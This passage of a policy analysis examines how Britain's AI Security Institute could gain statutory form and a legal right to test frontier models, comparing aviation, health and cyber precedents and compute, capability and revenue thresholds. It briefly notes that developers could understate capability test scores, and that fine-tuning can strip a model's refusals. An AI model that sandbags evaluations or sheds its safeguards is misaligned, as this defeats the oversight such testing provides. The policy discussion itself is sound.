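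Ritchie also doubts that companies' goodwill will last. Companies now get free expert help from AISI. As models become more dangerous, companies may be less willing to learn about new risks, because a warning they ignored could later help someone sue them for negligence. Voluntary sharing might then decline just as it became most important. A legal right to test would deal with that problem whether or not AISI could also punish companies.

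### Three ways to divide the work

**AISI as the regulator.** ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a brief from 2025, would turn AISI into an independent regulator with three kinds of licence:

- a training licence for developers whose models need more than 10^25 calculations to train, with a plan for reducing risks and shutting a system down
- a compute licence for data centres and cloud companies that can perform more than 10^17 calculations a second, which would have to track their hardware and check who their customers were
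- an application licence for companies that build on a licensed model, with automatic approval if they do not make it significantly more capable

An AI Security Board, advised by a group of scientists, would set the thresholds and could order developers to shut down a model. Some abilities would be illegal in models of any size.

A single body could act faster, because the people who found a danger would not have to persuade a second organisation to stop it. But one of the brief's prohibitions is that AI systems "should not improve or develop other AI systems", and AI already leads a growing share of Anthropic's research and development. If AISI enforced the brief literally, it would be in conflict with Anthropic from the first day, and it is hard to imagine the company's engineers continuing to show AISI their unfinished safeguards. ControlAI might well accept losing that access, given its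 wish to ban superintelligence.

Ritchie prefers a separate regulator advised by AISI, with strict limits on what the two bodies could tell each other. He points out that companies already trust AISI not to pass their secrets to existing regulators, such as Ofcom and the Competition and Markets Authority. The Ada Lovelace Institute also wants a dedicated regulator. In July 2026 it proposed powers to compel access for testing, set conditions for release and intervene when someone identifies harm, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026).

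The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants a power to restrict or halt deployment. It also says the voluntary cooperation and access to talent behind AISI's work must be "protected and strengthened". Those aims are easiest to reconcile if a separate regulator holds the power to pause or ban a model and AISI supplies technical advice.

It would be hard to decide what AISI may tell a separate regulator. Developers will treat a conversation with AISI as a conversation with the regulator if AISI can pass on everything, but a regulator that is told nothing might approve a model that AISI knows to be dangerous. The regulator would also need enough technical staff to understand AISI's advice, and Britain has few people who can do this work.

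One solution would be for the law to protect what developers tell AISI in confidence but let AISI report what its tests show. Suppose an engineer admits that the company rushed its safeguards, and AISI then breaks them. The admission would stay protected, but AISI could report the test result because it could have obtained it without the admission. Some cases would be awkward, since the admission may have led the testers to the weakness, but courts and investigators already deal with similar problems.

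**AISI could remain only an adviser**, as it is now. Narayan told Parliament in April 2026 that AISI's role was to build evidence about risks and inform government decisions. Its advice can be influential, as its letter to Burnham was, but Burnham could not have used that letter to delay a model.

The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* warns that becoming a regulator would threaten AISI's standing as a trusted technical body, but accepts that a new regulator for frontier AI "may eventually be needed". It therefore mainly argues against having one body both test and regulate models, and gives less support to ministers who want no regulator at all.

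### Do people speak more freely to investigators who cannot punish them?

British aviation has separated investigation from regulation for decades. The Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) finds out why aircraft crash, and the Civil Aviation Authority licenses pilots and airlines. The AAIB's only purpose is to prevent further accidents, so its inspectors do not assign blame. They make safety recommendations, and the regulator or manufacturer decides whether to follow them.

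The law also protects what witnesses tell the inspectors. In 2015 a vintage jet crashed at the Shoreham air show and killed 11 men. Sussex Police asked the High Court for the AAIB's material, including its interviews with the pilot, who had survived. The court released film from the cockpit but refused to release the interviews, because it thought disclosure would discourage people from speaking openly to inspectors in future. This distinction between recordings of events and statements made in confidence is much the same as the one suggested above for AISI.

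This supports keeping AISI separate from a regulator, but not leaving its access to models voluntary. AAIB inspectors can enter a crash site, take the flight recorders and require witnesses to answer questions, and anyone who obstructs them commits an offence. The AAIB, like AISI, is part of a government department, so a body can have such powers without leaving Whitehall.

The comparison is weaker on timing. The AAIB usually investigates after an accident, when everyone agrees that something went wrong and the airline wants to know why. AISI tests a product that may never hurt anyone, days before its developer hopes to start selling it. The pilot at Shoreham had reason to fear prosecution, but a developer mostly fears delay and bad publicity, which protecting confidences would do little to prevent.

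The Health Services Safety Investigations Body, which investigates risks to patients in England, is a closer model for legislation. Since October 2023, its investigators have had statutory powers to enter premises, seize documents and require people to answer questions, but they cannot decide who was to blame. In return, the law prohibits them from disclosing most of what they collect, and anyone who knowingly breaks that rule can be prosecuted. A court can order disclosure only if it decides that the interests of justice outweigh the harm to safety investigations, including the risk that witnesses will say less.

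As an exception, investigators may pass on protected material when this is necessary to deal with a serious and continuing risk to patients or the public, but only to someone who can deal with it, and only as much as that person needs. A similar rule would let AISI tell a regulator about a model that could help with a biological attack without handing over everything it knew about the developer. Developers would know this and might withhold their most serious information. But AISI would still have its test results, and it could not responsibly keep such a risk secret anyway.

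The health case is limited evidence about candour. The Act shows that Parliament believed staff would speak more freely with legal protection, but not that they disclosed more. The government has since agreed to end the investigators' organisational separation from the regulator. In July 2025 a review by Penny Dash recommended making them a distinct branch of the Care Quality Commission, which regulates health care, and ministers evidently thought internal rules could protect confidences within a single organisation. AISI also deals with some of the richest companies in the world and their lawyers, whereas a nurse who describes a mistake is often a junior employee afraid of losing a career.

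In the third case, the body that companies confide in does not compel them to do anything. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helps hacked organisations, while the Information Commissioner's Office can fine them for failing to protect personal data. A hacked company might therefore hesitate to call the NCSC. To reassure companies, the two bodies have agreed that the NCSC will not pass a company's information to the Commissioner without the company's consent, and that the Commissioner can reduce a company's fine if it worked with the NCSC.

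The second promise has had some effect. Advanced, a software supplier to the National Health Service, suffered a ransomware attack in 2022. The Commissioner proposed a fine of £6.09 million but settled in 2025 on £3.07 million, partly because the company had cooperated with the NCSC and other authorities. An AI regulator could offer developers a similar reduction for being open with AISI, so that the risk of a fine would encourage them to cooperate with AISI rather than discourage them.

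Even with confidentiality, some attacks go unreported, and in 2023 officials from both bodies wrote that they were increasingly worried about them. The Commissioner also doesn't rely on the NCSC for information, because companies must normally report a breach of personal data to the Commissioner within 72 hours if it puts people at risk, regardless of whom else they have told. AI developers have no equivalent duty to report a dangerous model. A hacked company also needs help, so it has a stronger reason to contact the NCSC than a developer preparing to launch a product has to contact the Institute.

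The British cases give good support for separating the tester from whoever imposes penalties, but almost no support for the claim that a tester must lack legal powers to get candid information. Investigators in aviation and health can compel evidence, and the regulator in cyber security receives its own compulsory reports.

### What have the developers and AISI said?

The developers have said little in public about whether they would tell AISI less if it gained powers. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* quotes Jack Clark of Anthropic calling testing by outsiders "a really important part of the AI ecosystem". In a stronger remark quoted by Ritchie, Clark says that if it matters so much when individual companies change their self-regulation, that is a "giant flashing sign" that the subject should be regulated. Clark does not commit Anthropic to supporting a British regulator in either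 remark, but he plainly does not think that regulation and cooperation are incompatible.

The Business Committee heard from four developers and de Zoete before it called the lack of statutory access a gap. The witnesses did not persuade the committee that legal powers would do more harm than good, whatever they said about the value of trust.

AISI says it is not seeking to impose requirements. This shows how it wants companies to see it, but not how companies would act if Parliament imposed the requirements and another body enforced them.

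Anthropic's conduct in the United States is evidence that developers will deal with testers who work alongside people with power over them. CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, belongs to the Commerce Department, which made Anthropic withdraw two models in June. Anthropic still promised in September to work with the government on wider access to Mythos 5.1. An American company can hardly avoid its own government, and Britain has much less leverage. But the example suggests that a developer's cooperation depends at least as much on what it stands to lose as on whether the tester poses a threat to it.

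### Could AISI depend less on early access?

Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that AISI should expand work that no company or foreign government can interrupt. They start with Inspect, AISI's free software for running evaluations, which other national institutes and independent testers already use. With steady funding, Inspect could become the standard tool, so new testing firms would not have to build their own.

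They also want AISI to help set the requirements for firms that check AI used in essential services. The UK Accreditation Service could then certify firms that met them, so government departments would know which ones to hire. The government estimates that the British market for such checks could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030 with the right support. That seems optimistic, since the industry now adds a little more than £1 billion a year to the economy, but AISI's help could be useful even if the industry were much smaller than the government expects.

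They also suggest research on problems that companies have neglected, such as how to identify an AI agent and trace what it has done. AISI could do much of this with public models. It would also have something besides a test to offer developers, and it could risk being blunter with any one of them.

This would make AISI a more independent adviser and give a future regulator a supply of qualified testers. It would not replace early access, because Inspect can test a model only if someone provides it, and a certified firm has no more right than AISI to demand one. Access also helps AISI recruit. AISI promises applicants "priority access to top models", one of the few things it can offer that a better-paid job at a single laboratory cannot. If it lost that access, some of the people who maintain Inspect and do the research might leave.

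## What legal form could a statutory institute take?

An arm's-length body created by Act would suit AISI best. The Act could copy the rules that protect the head of the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), which publishes the official forecasts for Britain's public finances. It could also copy the freedom over pay and purchasing that Parliament gave the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). But neither the OBR nor ARIA can compel private companies, so an Act modelled on theirs would make AISI harder to close or silence but still let developers refuse to give it a model.

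### The four forms

Under the Cabinet Office's *Public Bodies Handbook*, the form of an arm's-length body should depend on how much freedom from ministers it needs to do its job.

Parliament could leave AISI as a **unit inside a department** and give its staff specific powers. Britain's air accident investigators, who belong to the transport department, already work this way. This is probably the quickest way to create a right to test models, because nobody has to change employer, but it would not make AISI more independent.

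An **executive agency**, such as the Met Office, is "administratively distinct" from its department but legally still part of it, according to *Public bodies reform*, a government guide. Civil servants run it, the department funds it and the minister answers to Parliament for it. AISI would gain a clearer identity as an executive agency, but a minister could abolish it without asking Parliament.

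An **arm's-length body created by an Act of Parliament** can be a separate legal entity with its own board. ARIA, which funds ambitious research, and the OBR each have their own Act, but the Acts protect them in very different ways.

The last option is an **independent regulator**. In *From Turing to Tomorrow*, Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025) proposed a flexible regulator for the most advanced AI that would work from broad principles. ControlAI proposed an independent AISI "under" DSIT. Many British regulators have a sponsoring department, but the Electoral Commission, which Parliament created in 2000 to oversee elections and party funding, answers to MPs instead.

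| Form | Who appoints and dismisses its head? | Who sets its budget? | Can ministers direct it? | Can it publish unwelcome findings? | How could a later government close it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit with named powers | The department | The department | Yes, unless the Act says otherwise | Only with ministers' agreement, unless the Act requires publication | By announcement, though the powers would stay in law until Parliament repealed them |
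| Executive agency | The department | The department | Yes | Usually only with ministers' agreement | By ministerial decision |
| Arm's-length body like ARIA | A minister appoints and can dismiss the chair; the chair appoints the chief executive | A minister, through grants | On national security, and through conditions on grants | Yes, unless a national security direction prevents it | By a new Act, or after ten years by regulations that both Houses approve |
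| Arm's-length body like the OBR | The Chancellor, with the consent of a Commons committee | The Treasury | Only through published guidance | Yes, and it must publish its reports | By a new Act |
| Regulator like the Electoral Commission | The monarch, at the request of the Commons | Parliament, after a committee of MPs has examined it | No, though a 2022 Act let ministers issue a policy statement it had to consider | Yes | By a new Act |

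### What makes a body independent?

The OBR's best protection is the rule on dismissing its chair. Under the *Budget Responsibility and National Audit Act 2011*, the Chancellor can dismiss the chair only on listed grounds, such as misconduct, and only with the consent of the Commons Treasury Committee. The Chancellor also needs the committee's consent to appoint the chair, who can serve up to two five-year terms. With the same protection against dismissal, AISI's head could publish an embarrassing result about a company that ministers were courting and expect to keep the job.

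ARIA's chair has much less protection. Under the *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022*, a minister can dismiss the chair on any grounds the minister "considers appropriate".

AISI is much closer to ministers than either body. Until the end of September 2026, Jade Leung was both its chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) credits Leung with helping to build AISI's research programme, and quotes Narayan thanking Leung for securing an AI deal with Ukraine and establishing "AI Growth Zones" across the country. Holding both roles must have helped AISI's findings reach Downing Street quickly. It also meant that one person was promoting AI investment while helping to run the body that looks for dangers in AI companies' products, a combination that an Act could forbid.

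Ministers would still need some say over how AISI spends public money. The OBR has to follow guidance in a charter written by the Treasury, but the Treasury must publish draft changes and cannot use the guidance to dictate the OBR's methods. A similar rule would let ministers ask AISI for more work on biological weapons without letting them choose the tests or tone down the results.

An institute's independence is worth less if ministers can avoid asking for its advice. In September 2022 the Chancellor, Kwasi Kwarteng, announced large tax cuts without an OBR forecast. Parliament changed the law in 2024 so that the OBR must assess major tax and spending measures even if the Treasury does not ask. AISI would likewise need the right to start an investigation without a minister's request.

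Both Acts do little to protect funding. The Treasury pays the OBR what it "considers appropriate", and ARIA depends on grants to which a minister can attach conditions. When the government said in January 2025 that it intended to make AISI a statutory body, it left the institute's funding to spending reviews, according to SCL's *UK Government issues response to the AI Opportunities Action Plan*. A government that disliked AISI could therefore halve its budget without amending its Act. Parliament could make this harder by requiring a multi-year budget and letting AISI tell a Commons committee if it is underfunded.

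The Tony Blair Institute also saw a strong case for exploring industry contributions to the cost of safety testing, which are common in regulated sectors. But an Act without powers over developers could not make them pay. If AISI relied on voluntary payments from the companies it tests, it would be less independent than it is now.

### Salaries, purchasing and secrets

The OBR's staff are civil servants, and the minister for the civil service has to approve their terms. HM Treasury's *Chair Budget Responsibility Committee* (2026) advertised the top job at £150,000 to £208,100 a year. That is a high salary in government, but a leading AI laboratory can pay an experienced researcher several times as much.

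ARIA employs its own staff outside the civil service and decides what to pay most of them, though a minister has to consent. The same arrangement would help AISI compete for a few people with rare skills. AISI could not match the laboratories' pay generally, because ten researchers on £1 million each would use a sixth of a £60 million budget. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that AISI already recruits very good technical staff on lower salaries than the private sector offers. The more realistic aim is therefore to narrow the gap enough that people can afford to stay.

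The 2022 Act also exempted ARIA from the ordinary public procurement rules. This exemption might suit AISI even better than the freedom over pay. If a developer offers AISI nine days to test a model, AISI cannot spend six weeks running a competition to hire a virologist. Parliament could limit the exemption to urgent testing and require AISI to publish the contracts afterwards.

AISI should not copy ARIA's exemption from the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to ask for official records. The Act already exempts national security information and commercial secrets. Ministers have also refused to list the models AISI receives, which already makes the present system hard to judge.

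Secrecy is the best argument for keeping AISI inside government, because some of its tests depend on what DSIT called "very sensitive knowledge". The OBR carries out its functions on behalf of the Crown, the legal term for the state, while ARIA is legally separate from the Crown. If AISI followed ARIA's model, it would need formal agreements with the intelligence agencies about what information its staff could see and where they could store it.

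That would take effort but is clearly possible. The Atomic Weapons Establishment, which makes Britain's nuclear warheads, is an arm's-length body. ARIA's Act also lets other organisations second staff to it, and a similar provision for AISI would let intelligence officers work there without leaving their agencies. Parliament could also combine the two models by keeping AISI within the Crown, like the OBR, while giving it control over pay.

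### How long would it take?

The Office for Budget Responsibility is the more encouraging precedent. The government set it up without legislation in May 2010, and its Act became law ten months later. Members already in post could stay without a second vote by the Treasury Committee. AISI also has staff and work under way, so it could keep testing while Parliament debated a bill.

ARIA took longer because it had to start from nothing. Ministers set out the idea in December 2019, and the Act became law in February 2022.

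The Cabinet Office's *The Approvals Process for the Creation of New Arm’s Length Bodies* requires a department to get approval from Cabinet Office ministers and the Chief Secretary to the Treasury before it announces a new body. This applies to executive agencies too, so choosing that form would avoid the time needed to pass a bill through Parliament but not the negotiations within government.

A temporary arrangement could also become permanent. The government created the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation in 2018 intending to make it independent, but never did. The Tony Blair Institute thinks this reduced the centre's effectiveness and warned in 2024 against repeating the mistake with AISI.

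### Who would answer for AISI's mistakes?

When AISI's July test affected people outside the exercise, MPs could question Narayan, the minister responsible. If AISI were independent, a minister could reply that its board was responsible. The Act establishing it would therefore have to make someone else answerable to MPs.

In November 2025 the OBR's Budget forecast became available online before the Chancellor delivered the Budget. The OBR's chair, Richard Hughes, resigned within a week. The OBR had an identifiable person who took responsibility, which is harder to arrange when civil servants and ministers share decisions.

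The 2011 Act also requires annual reports, an audit by the state's auditor and an outside review of the OBR's work at least every five years. Models change so much in six months that AISI would need more frequent reviews. It would also need an outside investigation whenever a test harmed or targeted someone who had not agreed to take part.

Compensation for harm caused by the institute would depend on its legal form. A person harmed by the OBR can sue it as if it were a government department. ARIA is legally separate from the state and would face a claim itself, so an AISI set up the same way would need insurance or a Treasury guarantee before it handled a model with its safeguards off.

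Another gap in ARIA's Act is that it lets ministers make rules on conflicts of interest but does not require them to. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's complaint about Matt Clifford, who remained ARIA's chair while working for Anthropic, shows why AISI's Act should impose such rules from the start.

### What would a short AISI Act contain?

Leaving aside any duty on developers, the Act would need clauses saying that:

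- AISI exists as a public body, with the job of testing advanced AI, researching its risks and advising the government and the public.
- A minister appoints the chair for a fixed term and needs a Commons committee's consent to appoint or dismiss that person.
- Ministers can set broad priorities in a published document but cannot dictate methods or findings, and can give orders only on national security.
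- AISI can begin its own investigations and must publish its results, except for details that would endanger security or expose trade secrets.
- AISI receives a budget for several years at a time, sets its own pay within that budget and can buy urgent help quickly.
- The intelligence agencies can share secrets with AISI, whose staff commit an offence if they leak them.
- AISI must contain the models it tests, report its own accidents and accept outside review.
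- Board members and senior staff must declare their interests and wait before joining a company they have tested.
- AISI's staff, equipment and contracts transfer from the Cabinet Office on a set date.
- Ministers cannot close AISI for ten years, and after that need the approval of both Houses.

The bill would need to define "ministers" carefully. Acts usually give powers to "the Secretary of State", but the Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster, a senior minister in AISI's current department, does not hold that title.

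Even the last clause would not make AISI permanent, because a later Parliament could repeal the Act. But a government would have to win votes in both Houses to close the institute, whereas today it could do so with an announcement.

None of the ten clauses requires a developer to do anything. Similarly, ARIA's Act lets the agency demand information only from people it funds, as a condition of the funding. AISI could attach similar conditions to research grants, but they would have no practical effect on OpenAI or Google.

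A government statement on the UK Parliament website shows that Labour originally planned to give AISI a statutory footing and to place separate requirements on the developers of the most powerful models. The government intended the statutory footing to strengthen AISI's "voluntary collaboration role" with developers, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. If Parliament had passed only that part, AISI would have become a statutory body with no more right to see a new model than before.

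An Act with only these ten clauses would have let AISI tell Parliament, without first asking a minister, which developers had shared their latest models and which had not. But it would not have got AISI a copy of Mythos 5.1 in September.

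## Which developers and models should a testing duty cover?

A testing duty should apply to a short list of developers and cover each new general-purpose model they make. Parliament could have developers added to the list automatically once they train a very large model, and let ministers add others whose smaller models turn out to be dangerous. A compute threshold, a legal trigger based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, would not be enough without the list. For example, most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 fall below the threshold in California's law.

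### How a compute threshold works

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. For each token of training data, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to improve the parameters. This gives a simple estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A model with 400 billion parameters and 30 trillion training tokens therefore needs 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) operations, or 7.2 × 10^25 (72 followed by 24 zeros). Developers choose the parameter and token counts before training starts, so under a compute threshold they know months ahead whether the law will cover a model, which is more warning than any other trigger gives.

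The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks but can argue that its model should be an exception.

California's threshold is ten times higher. Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations, and places extra duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025).

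New York amended its RAISE Act in 2026 to identify large developers by California's revenue test instead of by their computing, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The governor signed the amendments on 27 March, and they take effect on 1 January 2027 (Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026)). Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

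| Law | Compute threshold | Company test for extra duties | In force | Who can change the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 operations | None | Since August 2025 | The European Commission |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Revenue above $500 million | Since January 2026 | The legislature, with official advice every year from 2027 |
| New York's RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations | Revenue above $500 million, including affiliates | From 1 January 2027 | The legislature, with official advice every year from 2028 |

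The American thresholds trigger lighter obligations than a testing duty would. The amended text from the New York State Senate requires large developers to publish summaries of their own risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators were involved, but it does not require them to give the state a model to test. Publishing a summary requires almost no work from the government, whereas testing a model can occupy AISI's specialists for weeks, so a threshold chosen for disclosure may not suit testing in Britain.

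California may soon go further. In November 2026 a state report recommended baseline standards for all AI companies and independent testing throughout development, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The recommendations have not changed the law's threshold, which remains 10^26. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) urge the state to settle several design choices early, including which companies the existing law should cover.

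### Why the number goes out of date

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, the ability that takes 7.2 × 10^25 operations today will take 1.2 × 10^25 in a year, barely above the European threshold, and 2 × 10^24 in two years, a fifth of that threshold.

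The sixfold figure is uncertain, but a much slower rate would only delay the problem. If efficiency improved threefold a year, a model with the same ability would need only 8 × 10^24 operations after two years, and no law in the table would cover it.

This is already affecting the higher threshold. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used under 10^26 operations. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, cites a clarification that this figure includes the later stages of training. A commenter there noted that Anthropic's largest models, such as Mythos and Fable, could still have used more.

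If Britain copied California's threshold and applied it model by model, it would have no right to test most of these models. The European threshold would cover more of them, but how many is unclear, because Kaplan wrote that many had used "considerably less" than 10^26. He also said that public estimates of the company's training compute had typically been too high. AISI therefore could not rely on outside estimates to enforce a threshold and would need the developer's own records.

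Lowering the threshold every year to keep pace with a sixfold annual gain would take it from 10^25 to about 3 × 10^23 within two years. It would then cover many more developers, most of whose models would have only abilities that AISI had already seen in others. AISI would learn little from testing the fiftieth model with a given ability, even if that ability was dangerous. A testing duty meant to give early warning should therefore concentrate on developers near the frontier, with known dangers left to rules on safeguards and misuse.

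Whatever threshold Parliament chose, someone would need the power to change it quickly. An early version of California's SB 53 would have let the state's Attorney General adjust which developers it covered. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee records that the bill's sponsors removed this power in response to opposition and replaced it with yearly advice to the legislature. They also raised the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million and excluded models below the compute threshold.

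That may work in California, which passes hundreds of substantial laws a year. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that because a national legislature is slower, a federal version would need an agency that could adjust the law's coverage. The argument applies to Britain too, where ministers promised an AI bill in 2024 and have yet to introduce one. Parliament could put the threshold in secondary legislation, which a minister could change with a vote in each House.

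### Could the law use capability instead?

A capability trigger would apply the testing duty to a model based on what it can do in tests. The law would list dangerous abilities, such as breaking into protected networks or helping a novice make a biological weapon, and specify how well a model would have to perform for the duty to apply.

Some developers already use such lists to govern themselves. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes safety frameworks that name in advance the abilities too risky to release without adequate safeguards. Tests for these abilities can compare how novices perform with and without a model's help, as AISI's virus study did.

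ControlAI's draft *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* shows how a British statute could list the abilities to watch. The bill goes far beyond testing, since it would ban superintelligence, but it defines four such abilities: cyber attack, manipulating people, acquiring money and developing dangerous technology. Ministers could add others if both Houses agreed. They could also specify tests whose results would count as evidence of an ability but not as conclusive proof, which is sensible given how much testers can miss.

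However, the draft counts an ability only if the AI system can use it with little or no human direction. A testing law would have to drop this condition to cover a model that could teach a terrorist to make a virus but could not make one by itself.

The larger problem with a capability trigger is that a developer would have to test a model to find out whether it had to let AISI test it. A developer that wanted to avoid the duty could use poor prompts, allow few attempts and report a low score. Even an honest low score would be weak grounds for exemption, because it sets only a lower bound on what the model can do.

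The law could partly avoid the circle by looking at a developer's earlier models. OpenAI has already concluded that GPT-6 Astra reached its Critical level for cybersecurity. It would be reasonable to presume that OpenAI's next flagship model can do at least as much, and to require access without waiting for a new score. Newcomers have no earlier models, so for them the law could use compute to decide who must run a short set of standard tests, and use the results to decide which models AISI examines in full.

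A general capability score would be simpler than a list of dangers, but too imprecise for a legal boundary. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one number. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of about 154, with a confidence interval from 151.5 to 158.4. If the law applied to models scoring above 155, Google and AISI could reasonably disagree about whether it covered Gemini 3 Pro. An average can also miss a model that is mediocre at most things but exceptionally good at hacking.

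Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, makes the deeper objection that no existing scale guarantees that each extra point means the same improvement. This is a serious problem for forecasting progress, but less so for a trigger, which only has to separate models above a line from those below it. Lewis's other point, that every benchmark measures something related to ability rather than ability itself, does apply to a trigger.

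Pretraining loss is a possible compromise between compute and capability. It measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, and lower is better. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on loss and stop at each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan published Anthropic's figures in response.

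Loss would reflect gains in efficiency that a compute threshold misses, and the developer could measure it without building a simulated company network. But it does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. Two models with the same loss could therefore differ greatly in their ability to carry out cyber attacks. AISI could reasonably ask for the figure, but the law should not depend on it.

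### Revenue, users and designation

A revenue test excludes small companies and is easy to check from published accounts. But revenue is a poor guide to how dangerous a company's models are. A start-up could raise billions of pounds and train a frontier model before it has any sales. Because the American laws use the previous calendar year's revenue, they can also be slow to cover a company that is growing quickly.

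New York adds together the revenue of a developer and its affiliates, so a large company cannot avoid the revenue test by putting its model in a small subsidiary. A proposed Californian ballot measure, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, includes tests that would also cover well-funded start-ups, such as having raised more than $1 billion for AI development or employing more than 500 AI staff worldwide. It also includes a separate capability requirement, so a company would not qualify on size alone.

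User numbers are a poor trigger for pre-release testing because an unreleased model has no public users. A law could count the users of the developer's previous model instead, but Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to selected organisations, and a model with few users can still be dangerous. Nobody can reliably count the users of an open-weight model, since people can copy it and run it privately. User numbers suit rules about harm at scale, and Britain's Online Safety Act already uses them to decide which websites have the heaviest duties. For AISI, they are more useful after release, as a reason to test a popular model again.

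Designation means that a minister or regulator names a particular developer or model. This is the most flexible trigger, and the EU uses it as a backstop. The Commission can designate a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations if its abilities or reach justify it. One British precedent is the Competition and Markets Authority's power to designate technology companies for special competition rules, but the authority has up to nine months to investigate each company. An AI developer could release two or three models in that time, so a testing law would have to allow much faster decisions and generally apply designation to developers rather than individual models.

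Ministers could use the power arbitrarily, or spare a company whose investment they wanted. ControlAI's draft includes useful protections in its rules for companies that supply computing power: a minister would have to give reasons for each designation, publish a register and review it at least once a year. A testing law could add advice from AISI and a quick appeal.

### Modified models

Developers and their customers often train a finished model further on new data, a process called fine-tuning. If each small change counted as a new model, AISI would have thousands to consider, but if none did, a developer could get one version tested and release a more dangerous one.

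California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered a fine-tuned version of a large model if the extra training cost more than $10 million and exceeded a compute limit. European guidance instead treats a company that modifies someone else's model as a new developer if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the 400-billion-parameter model above, that would be 2.4 × 10^25 operations.

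New York's law counts the compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as for the original training, so a developer cannot avoid the threshold by splitting training into stages. But the law covers a company only if it has itself used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations. A firm that makes a small change to another company's very large model is not covered.

Each of these rules spares ordinary customers, but compute and cost are bad measures of how dangerous a modification is. Removing a model's refusals can take very little training compared with creating the model. A better rule for a listed developer would cover any update that adds a dangerous ability or weakens a safeguard, whatever it cost. Routine changes would need only a short notice to AISI.

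Distillation, in which a developer uses a large model or its output to train a smaller one, creates a different gap. The smaller model may be well below the compute threshold even though it can do much of what the larger one can. New York's original bill, published by the New York State Senate, defined distillation and had a separate compute-cost test of $5 million for distilled models, but the amended definitions no longer mention distillation. Britain could close the gap by asking listed developers to report distilled models along with their others.

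### Open-weight models and Chinese developers

Open-weight models need testing before release more than closed ones do, because developers lose control of the weights once they publish them (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Anyone can then fine-tune a model to stop it refusing requests. AISI should test open-weight models without their safeguards, since some people will use them that way. This would also reduce the need to pursue everyone who modifies a model later.

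Some people who publish open-weight models are academics or hobbyists, and the threshold would normally exclude them. New York also exempts universities in the state when they do academic research. A British exemption should end if a university plans to publish the weights of a model with a listed dangerous ability, because the purpose of the research does not limit what others can do with the model.

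Chinese developers make many of the leading open-weight models. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warned that these models could become widely embedded in the British economy because they are cheap and easy to use. They could easily fall below a compute threshold. As of October 2025, the latest models from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek fell below 10^26 operations (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Yet CAISI had found in tests that they were far more vulnerable to hijacking and jailbreaking than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

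The duty should apply to Chinese developers on the same terms as American ones. An exemption would put companies that cooperate with AISI at a disadvantage to those that don't. Whether a Chinese company would obey is a matter of enforcement, which a later section covers.

The law could also put duties on British companies that host or sell a foreign model. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that SB 53 and the RAISE Act cover only developers, while SB 1047 would also have covered compute providers and auditors. For pre-release testing, covering only developers is better, because a company that hosts a model usually does not have it until the developer releases it.

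### Small British firms

Most British AI companies rent a model from a larger developer and build a product on it. They should have no testing duty, because they do not control the model and AISI can get it from the developer.

A small firm that trains its own model would normally be far below any of the compute thresholds. A model with 10 billion parameters and a trillion training tokens takes 6 × 10^22 operations, less than a hundredth of the European threshold. But if efficiency kept improving sixfold a year, in just under three years the same amount of compute could train a model that now takes 10^25 operations. The California Legislature found in *California SB 53* (2025) that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might in future pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation. A permanent exemption for small firms would therefore be a mistake.

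### Four cases

The table applies the triggers to four invented models. The first belongs to an American laboratory with billions in revenue, which offers it to only 40 partners. The second is a Chinese open-weight model that is very good at cyber attacks, from a company with revenue of $200 million. The third is a version of the Chinese model that a British firm with 12 staff fine-tunes to find flaws in software. The fourth is a small model that a British bank with revenue of £10 billion trains to answer questions from 10 million customers.

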